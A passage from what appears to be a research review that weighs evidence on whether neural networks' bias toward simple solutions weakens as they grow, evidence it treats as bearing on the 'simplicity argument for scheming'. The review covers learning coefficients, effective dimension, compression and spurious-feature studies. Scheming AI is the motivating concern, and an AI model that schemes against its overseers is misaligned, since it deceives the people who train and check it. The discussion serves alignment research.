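The preference for lower rank weakens as the hidden layer widens. At 18 units the coefficients of the leading term are equal for the two matrices, and the rank-one matrix has only a much smaller advantage, which grows as log log n and is about 4 bits for a million examples. At 19 units the leading term still favours neither matrix.

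Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) proved in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that λ in a linear network is half the number of independent conditions the weights must meet to produce a given matrix. With two hidden units, a rank-two matrix needs both units and leaves only 4 free directions among the 40 parameters. A rank-one matrix leaves 12, mainly because the spare unit can have outgoing weights of zero and any ten incoming weights. With 19 hidden units, the network can produce any matrix in so many ways that the only remaining conditions are that each of the 100 entries is correct, so both matrices leave 280 free directions.

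Terms that don't grow with the data could still favour one matrix over the other. But if the weights are random and centred on zero, the entries of the product matrix in a very wide network are almost independent and Gaussian. The probability of landing near a given matrix then depends on the sizes of its entries, not its rank.

So a preference for simplicity that comes from counting parameter settings can disappear as a network grows. In the same two-layer linear network, however, the penalty from weight decay, the nuclear norm, does not change with width once the network is wide enough.

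Adding layers has the opposite effect. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for λ with any number of layers. As we add more hidden layers of 10 units to the same network, the difference in λ between rank two and rank one rises from 2 with two layers of weights to 3 with four, 3.5 with eight and 4 with sixteen. But if every hidden layer has 19 units, the difference is zero at any depth.

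*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) reports that in networks with only two distinct parameters, the learning coefficient can fall as layers are added, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

The table widens only the hidden layer. When developers enlarge a language model, they usually also widen the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, so the inputs and outputs of each internal layer grow too. If the linear network has 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs instead of 10 of each, the difference in λ rises from 2 to 24.5. Extra parameters remove the preference only if the hidden layer becomes wide compared with its inputs and outputs.

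Rank is only one kind of simplicity, and a linear network has no ReLUs, so we can't use the linear example to tell whether wide networks stop preferring repetitive functions like those in the seven-input experiment. The Gaussian result suggests that they keep some preference of this kind at any width. But the linear example shows that we can't assume a difference in complexity will fix the same number of weights in a larger network as in a smaller one.

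### Random networks compared with trained ones

Guess-and-check is possible on very small tasks, so we can test how width affects it. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared random networks that happened to fit the training data perfectly with networks that SGD had trained to fit the same data. An effect of width that is the same in both kinds of network probably comes from the architecture, while one that appears only in the trained networks comes from SGD.

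In one comparison, Peleg and Hein tested how well SGD and guess-and-check find networks that can tell handwritten zeros from sevens, given only 16 examples. They collected 2,000 networks from each method, all versions of LeNet, a small image classifier. Chiang and colleagues had run a similar comparison in 2023 and concluded that the architecture explains most of the networks' success on new images. When Peleg and Hein used the same initial weights as Chiang and colleagues, the SGD networks got 83.6% of new images right and the guess-and-check networks got 82.8%.

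But those initial weights were unusually large. Once a network classified every training image correctly, its outputs were so extreme that the loss was almost zero, and training practically stopped. When Peleg and Hein switched to a standard initialization, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a whole layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number doesn't change which class they choose.

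They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training nearly always improved their accuracy on new images. This is strong evidence against treating SGD as random sampling from all the networks that fit, at least on this task. Earlier work by Mingard and others had found SGD much closer to random sampling, but that work approximated the sampling with infinitely wide networks.

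To test the effect of width, Peleg and Hein trained LeNet at different fractions of its usual width. They also tested two other architectures and a second task, telling birds from ships in photographs. Even the narrowest networks could fit any labelling of the training images, so all of them were overparameterized.

Wider networks were clearly more accurate after training with SGD. Random networks that fitted the training data were about equally accurate at every width, apart from a small improvement among the narrower LeNets on the photographs. The probability that a random network fitted the training data also stayed the same across widths. If widening a network had weakened the prior's preference for the regular patterns in these images, both this probability and the accuracy of the random networks that fitted the data should have fallen.

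Chiang and colleagues claimed that random networks do improve with width. They grouped networks by a loss adjusted for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein show that this adjustment makes the comparison between widths unfair, and that a different adjustment reverses the result. Peleg and Hein's main comparison uses plain accuracy, which avoids the problem.

SGD therefore adds an effect that grows with width. The margin, which is how much an image must change before the network changes its answer, grew with width in trained networks but only slightly in random ones. Good solutions also existed in the narrowest network, since SGD found them there when it had 400 training images. With only a few images, SGD found comparably good solutions more easily in wide networks.

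As Peleg and Hein added layers, random networks always became less accurate, and trained networks either became less accurate or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions. Another possible explanation is that many deep random networks give every image the same label, which is a very simple function but can't fit two classes. The stronger preference for low rank in deep linear networks didn't make deeper networks more accurate here. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when they have enough data.

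On these tasks, widening a network did not weaken the preference that comes from counting parameter settings, and it did not explain why trained networks improved. This is moderate evidence against the idea that simplicity pressure fades with width. However, accuracy on new images measures simplicity only indirectly, because a function can be simple and still wrong, as a schemer's goal would be.

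The tasks were also tiny. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images in the comparisons that involved guess-and-check, because a random labelling of 32 images matches the right one only about once in four billion tries, and each further image halves the chance. Nobody can run guess-and-check on a language model, but researchers can estimate the learning coefficient around its trained weights.

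## Read the measurements of effective dimension across model sizes

Researchers can train networks of different sizes and estimate how complex each one is. In his December 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger expected the larger ones to be simpler, based on a pattern called double descent.

### Double descent

If we train larger and larger networks on the same data, their error on new examples first falls, then rises near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example. Beyond that size, the error falls again.

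Linear regression shows how this can happen. With 200 examples and 200 features, usually only one setting of the weights fits the data exactly, and those weights may have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With 2,000 features, many settings fit exactly, and gradient descent ends at the one with the smallest norm, which usually gives less erratic predictions.

Hubinger reasons that all networks beyond the threshold have zero training error, so a closer fit can't explain why the larger ones do better. The improvement has to come from which solutions training selects among those that fit. If training is roughly biased toward simplicity, the solutions it finds in larger networks must be simpler. He is talking about their "essential complexity", which is what would remain if we could ignore the noise in the weights. The weights contain a lot of noise, so he isn't claiming that they have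 a shorter description.

The claim covers only networks trained on the same data to zero error. Hubinger says that before training reaches zero error, a larger model can have more essential complexity than a smaller one. A commenter asked whether a person's model of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger answered that the person's model is probably more complicated, because the brain has learned from far more data.

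The inference assumes part of its conclusion. Hubinger says in a footnote that if two hypotheses fit equally well, Occam's razor implies that the one that generalizes better is simpler. Someone who doubts that training prefers simple solutions can explain better generalization in another way, such as by the larger margins that Peleg and Hein found in wider trained networks.

### Objections to the 2019 claim

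A commenter called samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. If developers stop once the error on held-out examples stops improving, larger models do better. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the bump in error, but he thought double descent still showed that bigger models have better inductive biases, as well as more room to fit data. Samsamoa thought both factors improve smoothly over the whole range of sizes. On that view, Hubinger's conclusion could still be true, but there is much less evidence for it.

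Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reversed the argument. He reasoned that larger models are more complex, so something odd must be going on in double descent. He accepted that the effect occurs in some situations, but not in most realistic ones. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) offers some support for this doubt. Its classifiers for CIFAR-100 photographs showed double descent in the loss on new images, but the researchers had to corrupt 20% of the training labels to get it in the share of images misclassified.

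Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, so that nothing beyond the threshold would matter for them. He has been right about pretraining, but current models are heavily overparameterized for much of their post-training.

Another of Shah's comments supports Hubinger. The idea that inductive biases fade comes from Bayesian statistics, where enough data overwhelm almost any prior. Shah pointed out that more data causes this, not more parameters. If the data supply 1,000 bits, they can narrow 2¹¹⁰⁰ candidate functions down to 2¹⁰⁰, but 2²⁰⁰⁰ candidates only to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. So if the model grows and the dataset stays the same, the choice of function should depend more on the biases.

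John Maxwell, also in the comments, objected to the word "simple", which in machine learning can mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description. A tall square wave, for example, is easy to describe but not smooth. A penalty on squared weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. The simplicity argument for scheming is about description length, so evidence that large networks learn smooth functions may not be relevant to it.

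### Counting the directions that the data determine

Effective dimension offers a way to check Hubinger's claim without assuming that better generalization means greater simplicity, because researchers can calculate it from the training data alone. If we move a trained network's weights slightly, the loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly changes in others. The Hessian, a matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives a set of perpendicular directions and an eigenvalue e for each, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Then

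effective dimension = sum of e/(e + z) over all the eigenvalues

where z is a positive constant that sets how much curvature counts as steep. A direction with e far above z adds almost 1, and one with e far below z adds almost nothing.

Suppose z = 1 and a network has eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1, plus 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The three largest contribute 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50 to the effective dimension, and the other thousand contribute about 0.001 each, or about 1 in total. The network therefore has 1,003 parameters but an effective dimension of only about 3.4. Adding 1,000 equally flat directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.001, nearly doubles the number of parameters but raises the effective dimension only to about 4.4.

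Extra parameters can therefore add very little to the effective dimension, but adding flat directions never lowers it. A larger network can have a lower effective dimension only if training reaches a point where the steep directions are fewer or less steep.

Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points from a spiral-shaped dataset. When they moved the weights by half their norm in a random combination of the 500 flattest directions, the classifier labeled every point as it had before. Moving the weights about a hundredth as far in the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

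Maddox and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different widths on CIFAR-100. Among the networks whose training loss was close to zero, wider ones had a lower effective dimension and a lower loss on new images. They suggest that flat regions take up much more of the parameter space as a network grows, which makes these regions easier for SGD to find. This result is the most direct support for Hubinger's claim, since the networks were trained on the same data and fit it about equally well.

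However, the calculation used only the 100 largest eigenvalues, so the result could never exceed 100. In the example with 1,003 parameters, counting only the three largest eigenvalues gives 2.4, and adding another thousand directions doesn't change that. A ResNet18 of standard width has about 11 million parameters, so if each uncounted direction had a curvature of only z/100,000, together they would add about 110. Maddox and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks for which they could compute every eigenvalue, which makes the result more credible but doesn't rule out a large contribution from millions of nearly flat directions.

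Width didn't always help either. When they varied both the width and the depth of another image classifier, the wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had a high effective dimension and did badly on new images. Deeper networks had a lower effective dimension and did better on new images. This is consistent with the stronger preference for low rank in deeper linear networks.

### Dividing by the number of parameters

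Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, also report a decline with size. They define effective dimension differently, using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities depend on its parameters. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 20,000 to 100,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, using 500,000 to 10 million. On both, effective dimension and the error on new images fell as the networks grew.

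But the quantity that fell was effective dimension divided by the number of parameters. Abbas and colleagues give an undivided effective dimension of 2.19 million for a CIFAR-10 network with about 10 million parameters. Their smallest CIFAR-10 networks had 500,000 parameters, and by this definition effective dimension can't noticeably exceed the number of parameters. So effective dimension itself must have risen at least fourfold while the number of parameters rose about twentyfold.

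Division can produce such a decline by itself. Suppose r directions are equally steep and all the others are completely flat. With p parameters, the definition gives

effective dimension = r × ln(1 + κp/r) / ln κ

where κ depends on the number of training examples and is about 868 for the 60,000 images used here. For 100 steep directions and 1,000 parameters, the effective dimension is 134, or 13.4% of the parameters. With 10,000 parameters it is 168, or 1.7%. The share has fallen eightfold although the number of steep directions is the same.

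The falling share is evidence that larger networks leave more of their parameters unused. This supports Carlsmith's view that large networks have capacity to spare. It doesn't support the claim that larger networks are simpler, which would require the total effective dimension to fall.

The figure of 2.19 million is also hard to take literally. A Fisher matrix built from one gradient for each of 60,000 images has at most 60,000 nonzero eigenvalues, which limits the effective dimension to about 105,000 by the same formula. To save computation, Abbas and colleagues used an approximation that can have many more nonzero eigenvalues, and most of the 2.19 million probably comes from this approximation.

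Their experiment with random labels avoids the problem of dividing because the network's size stays fixed. Effective dimension rose as they replaced more of the training labels with random ones, so the measure seems to respond to how complicated a function the network has to learn.

### Riemannian dimension

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, don't divide by the number of parameters. They calculate what they call the Riemannian dimension from a trained network's internal features. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

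sum over layers of (units in the layer + units in the next layer) × effective rank

where a layer's effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which its features vary enough to matter. They widened seven of the nine hidden layers in networks trained on MNIST, and separately compared ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of their results, with the gap between training and test error in percentage points.

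| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 2.1 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 53.2 million | 1.9 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48.0 million | 2.1 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.5 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 10.0 million | 7.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 5.2 million | 6.4 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.8 |

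The Riemannian dimension often exceeds the number of parameters, so only its trend is informative. The dimension fell by a quarter as the MNIST networks widened and by about 70% as the ResNets deepened, apart from a rise at ResNet-32. The features used few directions in the wide networks. In the first widened layer, the effective rank was 61 when the layer had 64 units and 59 when it had 4,096.

The details weaken this evidence that larger networks are simpler. If we put the effective ranks for the MNIST networks into the simplified formula, the total rises with width, from about 14.8 million to 17.7 million. This is because a layer whose rank stays near 60 still adds more to the sum when it has more units. The reported decline therefore seems to come from the logarithmic factors. The error gap also shows no trend with width.

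The ResNet results depend heavily on how Li and Xu estimated the ranks. For large layers they used a random approximation that can't return a rank above one-eighth of the layer's dimension. In ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, every layer they list is at that limit. This probably explains the rise at ResNet-32, because adding layers at the limit increases the sum.

In ResNet-110, by contrast, most of the listed ranks are zero, including the input layer's. The features at that layer are the training images, which are the same for every network, so they can't explain the fall in rank there. In this method, the rank also depends on the size of the weights and on a cutoff that Li and Xu chose separately for each network. Batch normalization makes the size of many weights in a ResNet arbitrary, so part of the decline may be unrelated to what the network computes. Li and Xu also treated the ResNets as plain,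 fully connected networks when calculating the dimension, and they trained all the networks with weight decay.

### Compressing language models

If larger language models were simpler in Hubinger's sense, we might expect them to compress to a smaller total size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It used a checkpoint of each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The larger models had therefore trained on more data, and none of the models could fit its data exactly, so these models don't meet the conditions of Hubinger's claim.

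They proved an upper bound on how much worse a model can do on new tokens than on its training tokens. With V possible tokens, the bound is roughly

C log V + S√C + √(2C) + Q

where S measures how much the loss varies from token to token and Q is the loss added by rounding the weights. C is the model's complexity per training token. With 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, it is 4 × ln 2 / 20, or about 0.14 nats.

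The bound gets tighter for larger models because of changes in S and Q. C stays the same because the number of tokens per parameter and bits per weight do, and the two terms that depend only on C and V add about 2 nats at every size. According to the fitted curve, S falls from about 0.75 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.31 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers left out the largest model because it didn't round properly.

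Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information training puts into the weights, without counting parameters. For each training token, they subtracted the finished model's loss from the model's loss when the token first appeared in training. The sum of these differences is, up to small corrections, an upper limit on that information, because a model that improves only slightly over its whole training run can't have absorbed much. For a model with N parameters, the limit was about 600,000 × √N bits.

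For a model with a billion parameters, the limit is 19 billion bits, or 19 per parameter. This limit is loose, since Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of only about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the trend continued to 100 billion parameters, the limit would be 190 billion bits, or 1.9 per parameter. The exponent is uncertain (0.5, give or take 0.1), but on these figures the larger model may hold more information in total and still leave a larger share of its capacity unused.

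*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports an older result on image classifiers that is also evidence against total compressed size shrinking as models grow. Its compression method gave better guarantees for models with fewer parameters, although larger models tend to do better in practice. The paper suggests that more flexible compression methods might give larger models the better guarantees. A network's compressed size is only an upper limit on its complexity, so it may reflect the compression method more than the network.

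In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared the compressibility of Pythia models with estimates of their learning coefficient, for which a lower value means a simpler solution. The models had up to 6.9 billion parameters and were saved at many points in training. Those with higher estimated coefficients could be compressed less before their loss rose by a given amount. For quantization, the relation was nearly linear over much of training.

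Compression gives a useful independent check on estimates of the learning coefficient, because nobody knows the true value for a large transformer. But a correlation between the two measures doesn't show whether either one falls as models grow. To find that out, we would need to compare models of different sizes at equal loss and on the same data.

Wilson, who also worked on the ResNet18 measurements, cites a 2024 finding that larger language models have a stronger preference for simplicity, as shown by the lower estimated Kolmogorov complexity of the sequences they generate. This is some evidence that the preference doesn't fade with size, but it concerns the models' output, and a model that tends to generate repetitive sequences of numbers isn't necessarily more likely to end up with a simple goal.

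### Why a low total can mislead

The loss's curvature depends on the parameters that represent a function as well as on the function itself. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, and the loss is half the squared error on one training example with an input of 1 and a target of 1. At a = 1 and w = 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 2 and 0, and the effective dimension with z = 1 is 0.67. At a = 10 and w = 0.1, the unit computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are about 100 and 0 and the effective dimension is 0.99.

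Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this and compare only models with the same parameterization. Networks of different widths still don't share a natural scale for z. In the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, the nonzero eigenvalues for squared error are those of the neural tangent kernel. These grow in proportion to width, so the effective dimension rises if z stays fixed but stays about the same if z grows at the same rate.

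Normalization can have the opposite effect. Doubling the weights before a normalization step leaves the function unchanged but cuts the curvature in the directions of those weights to a quarter. A wider network whose weights had grown more would have a lower effective dimension without being any simpler.

A parameter can also be constrained where the curvature is zero. If the error is w⁴, the second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so w is counted as completely free when effective dimension is calculated. But the values of w that keep the error below ε form an interval of width 2ε^(1/4), which shrinks as ε does, and the learning coefficient is ¼ rather than the 0 it would be if w were free. Urdshals and colleagues argue that such flat directions matter more than curvature for how far a network can be compressed. They also say the theoretical basis for using the Hessian to measure effective dimension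 is weak.

The simplicity argument is about the difference in complexity between two networks of the same size, one with a simple goal and one with a complex goal. Even a perfect measure of total complexity wouldn't give us that difference, which is the penalty on the complex goal. Suppose the complex goal determines one more direction, with an eigenvalue of 100. With z = 1, that direction adds 0.99 to the effective dimension, whether the other directions contribute a total of 3.4, 4.4 or a million.

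Widening a classifier might halve its effective dimension because the wider network represents images more compactly. The extra effective dimension needed for a complex goal might also halve, but it could just as well stay the same or grow. To find out, researchers would have to train pairs of networks at several sizes. Both networks in a pair would fit the same data equally well, one with a simple rule and the other with a complex rule, and researchers would compare the gap in effective dimension across sizes. The studies by Maddox, Abbas, and Li and Xu compare networks of different sizes, not two solutions of different complexity at each size.

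## Compare which solution wins when a simple and a complex one both fit

A more direct test is to train networks of several sizes on a dataset that a simple rule and a complex rule both fit, then check which rule each network follows on examples where the two disagree. Hubinger's coloured shapes example is an informal version of this test.

### Networks that ignore the complex rule

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built an early version of this comparison with an exact definition of simplicity. Each example had 50 numerical features. On the first feature, the two classes lay on either side of zero, so one straight cut separated them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a rule needs to classify the examples from that feature alone, which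 is one for the first feature and four for each of the others. Any one of the 50 features was enough to classify every example.

They calculated randomized-feature scores to find out which features a trained network used. In each test example, they replaced one feature's value with the value from another randomly chosen example and left the other features unchanged, so the shuffled feature contained no information about the class. If the network's score drops to chance, the network depended on that feature, and if the score stays the same, the network ignored it. If a network drew on all 50 features, its score would drop very little when one of them was shuffled.

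Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied entirely on the simple feature. Shuffling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once made no difference. The same networks learned the complex features perfectly once the simple one was removed, so they had enough capacity to use them.

They found the same with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs.

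In another version, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, could still classify all of them. Shah and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, so the smallest had about 5,000 weights and the largest about 105,000. All of them got 94% to 95% of new examples right, and shuffling the simple feature reduced this to about 50% at every size.

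Their accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The simple feature can't account for that, so the networks must have fitted most of the remaining training examples in ways that didn't generalize to new ones. A network with spare capacity can therefore memorize the examples a rule gets wrong. The worse rule then has nearly the same training loss as the better one, and the preference for simplicity can determine which one the network learns.

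The same work includes a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of k units and d inputs. One input separates the classes with a single cut, while the classes form three bands along another. Ignoring constants and logarithms, training gives each hidden unit a weight of about 1/√k on the simple input and at most 1/√(dk) on the banded one. Both weights shrink as the layer widens, but the first stays at least about √d times as large as the second. The proof covers widths up to about d²/log d, which includes overparameterized networks.

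These results count against the idea that the preference disappears in larger networks, but they can't rule out that it weakens slightly, because the scores were already at their limit in the smallest networks. If a preference is ten times stronger than it needs to be to determine which solution wins, halving it won't change the score.

### Spurious features and memorized exceptions

A spurious feature correlates with the correct label in most of the training data but doesn't determine it. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network can learn to recognize the birds, or it can rely on the background and treat the waterbirds on land as exceptions.

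Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the size of models trained on such data. They measured worst-group error, the highest error rate across all combinations of label and spurious feature. In the CelebA photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, the spurious feature was gender, and the worst group was blond men. They weighted each example in the loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that every group had the same total influence. An example from a group that makes up 1% of the data, for instance, gets a weight of 100.

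| Dataset | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew, as in the second half of double descent. The larger models did worse only on the groups where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. On the synthetic data, larger models no longer did worse when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, which is good evidence that they had been relying on that feature.

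Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to the models' ability to memorize. A small model that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land, and the reweighted loss penalizes those mistakes heavily, so the model does better by learning to recognize the birds themselves. A large model can rely on the background and memorize the exceptions. Its training loss is zero whether it relies on the background or the birds, so the reweighting no longer matters.

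They then show why training would choose the background. In a linear model with many extra noise inputs, each example has its own nearly unique pattern of noise, and the model can memorize the example by putting weight on that pattern. Each memorized example adds to the weight norm, so the solution with the smallest norm tends to memorize the fewest examples.

Suppose there are 200,100 training examples, 100 of which are exceptions to the spurious feature. The core feature, which the label really depends on, is noisy and points the wrong way in about 16% of cases (the lowest noise level the theorem allows). A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize 100 examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize about 32,000. Once there are enough noise inputs, adding more doesn't change how much norm each memorized example adds, so making the model larger doesn't weaken the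 preference for the spurious feature.

The experiments show that the reweighted loss stops penalizing reliance on the spurious feature once a model can memorize the exceptions. They don't show that larger models have a stronger bias toward that feature. This fits both sides of the dispute about size, because the loss penalty goes to zero but training still selects among equally good solutions.

The outcome also depends on the data. When the researchers removed most of the majority examples to make all groups the same size, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data, and a large model trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data. Using the core feature now required much less memorization, so the same bias against memorizing favoured that feature.

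In the synthetic data, the two features were equally easy to compute, but the spurious one was less noisy and left fewer exceptions. The spurious rule therefore didn't win because it was simpler in itself, and "simple" here has to mean the length of the rule together with its exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size when they trained without reweighting. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training on image and language models of different widths and depths, some of them pretrained. Here too, size did no harm: larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Larger pretrained models consistently did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often appear in pairs labeled "contradiction".

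*AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two stayed the same. If average accuracy rises from, say, 80% to 88% and worst-group accuracy from 65% to 73%, the model has become better at the task, but there is no sign that it depends less on the shortcut.

### A penalty that width removes and one that it doesn't

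In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) work out how regularization and overparameterization each affect spurious features. They imagine cutting a boat out of a picture and putting an unrelated object, such as a truck, on the same blue background. If the model's output still varies with the original label, the model must be using the background. They measure this by the covariance between the output on the new picture and the original label.

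The analysis starts with linear regression, where the label depends only on the core feature. With more examples than input dimensions and no penalty on the weights, the model learns no spurious correlation on average. Adding a penalty on squared weights makes the model learn one, because spreading weight across two correlated features reduces the weight norm.

A case with two inputs shows the size of the effect. Suppose the label equals the core input, the spurious input has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and both have a variance of 1. Minimizing the expected squared error plus 0.04 times the sum of squared weights gives weights of about 0.91 on the core input and 0.07 on the spurious one. With a penalty coefficient of 0.004, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01.

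A spurious feature also has more influence if it is simple, by which Bombari and Mondelli mean that most of its variation lies along a few directions. They tested this on photographs of boats and trucks by processing the backgrounds to spread the variation more evenly. The more evenly they spread it, the less the model relied on the background.

To study overparameterization, they use a random-features model, a network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights while training adjusts only the output weights. If it has many more parameters than training examples, its predictions come close to those of linear regression with an effective penalty of

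effective penalty = r × m/n + (m/(μ²p)) × λ

where m is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the number of trainable parameters and λ the explicit penalty. The constants r and μ² depend on the activation function, and r is larger for more strongly curved ones.

With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples, r = 0.1 (roughly the value for tanh) and, for simplicity, μ² = 1, the first term is 0.04 at any width. With λ = 1, the second term falls from 0.04 at 20,000 parameters to 0.0004 at 2 million. Widening the model therefore removes nearly all of the explicit penalty's effect but does not weaken the implicit penalty. More data does shrink the implicit term, to 0.004 with 20,000 examples.

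The model therefore still relies partly on the spurious feature at any width, even with λ = 0. Bombari and Mondelli found that a trained two-layer network also learned spurious correlations with almost no explicit regularization. They prove that, for linear regression with enough data, tuning the penalty to minimize error on ordinary test examples leaves some spurious correlation in place, because the background helps identify boats as long as they usually appear on water.

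This is one of the clearest cases of a preference persisting in an overparameterized model. But the model's hidden features never change, and it effectively learns a linear function, so the "complex" alternative is never very complex.

### The claim that larger models have a stronger bias

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the bias towards simple solutions gets stronger as models grow. They offer this as one possible reason why different networks come to represent data in similar ways.

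Their experiments measure that similarity by listing each image's nearest neighbours according to two models and calculating the fraction that the lists share. If each list has ten images and four are on both, the alignment is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more closely aligned with each other. Language models that predicted text better were also more closely aligned with vision models.

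This is evidence of convergence, but a stronger preference for simplicity is only one possible cause. Huh and colleagues give two others. A larger model is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and a model trained on more tasks has fewer solutions that work for all of them. Either could make large models more alike even if training favored simple solutions no more strongly. The claim about simplicity therefore remains a conjecture after the alignment results.

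More direct evidence comes from the sequences that language models generate. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the finding Wilson cites about larger language models. Goldblum and colleagues had three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, generate sequences of 100 binary symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that reproduces it when repeated. A sequence of all zeros has a complexity of 1, and one that alternates between zero and one has a complexity of 2.

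| Source of the sequences | Average complexity before training | Average complexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Fair coin, for comparison | 98.36 | – |

Before training, the models were slightly biased toward repetition, by the same amount at every size. This fits the argument by Valle Pérez and colleagues that the prior over functions hardly changes as a network gains parameters. However, the three models span only about a sixfold range in size, and the measure covers only one kind of simplicity.

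After training, the larger models generated much simpler sequences. Most of the change came between Base and Medium, and going from Medium to Large added only about 2 points. Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas such as (2 + i) × i, where i is the position. The probability the models assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

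The difference between sizes appears only after training, so the larger models may have learned more from their text, which is full of repetition and regular patterns. The difference would then reflect what the models had learned about sequences, and it wouldn't show that training had led to simpler weights in the larger models.

In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared simple and complex solutions more directly. They gave models from Chronos, a family of time series forecasting models, the start of a series that followed a straight line or a single wave. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two continuations, one that kept the same pattern and one that added further waves.

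Yu and colleagues measured the complexity gap between the two continuations as the number of bits needed to specify the frequency, height and starting point of each added wave. If those take 4, 3 and 3 bits, two added waves make a gap of 20 bits. With no gap, the continuations are the same and each wins half the time. With a very large gap, the simple one wins with every model. In between, the simple continuation won more consistently with the large Chronos model than with the smaller models, and Yu and colleagues conclude that size amplifies the bias toward simplicity.

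But the simple continuation was also the better answer, because it extended the pattern the model had just seen. A better forecaster should therefore choose it more often, even without a bias toward simplicity. The researchers tried to keep the complex continuation plausible at small and medium gaps, partly by letting hints of the extra waves appear in the opening. This makes the comparison fairer, but a larger model may also weigh those hints more accurately.

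Both studies test what a trained model predicts, whereas the simplicity argument is about which model training produces. So they are weak evidence that training's bias toward simplicity grows with model size, though they make it harder to believe that large models have no preference for simplicity.

### More data can change which rule wins

The amount of training data affects these contests as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. This is the minimum description length principle. Leaving out the randomness that no rule can predict, the expected total is

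total length = length of the rule + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples. The length of the rule is a fixed cost, and the cost of its errors grows with the data.

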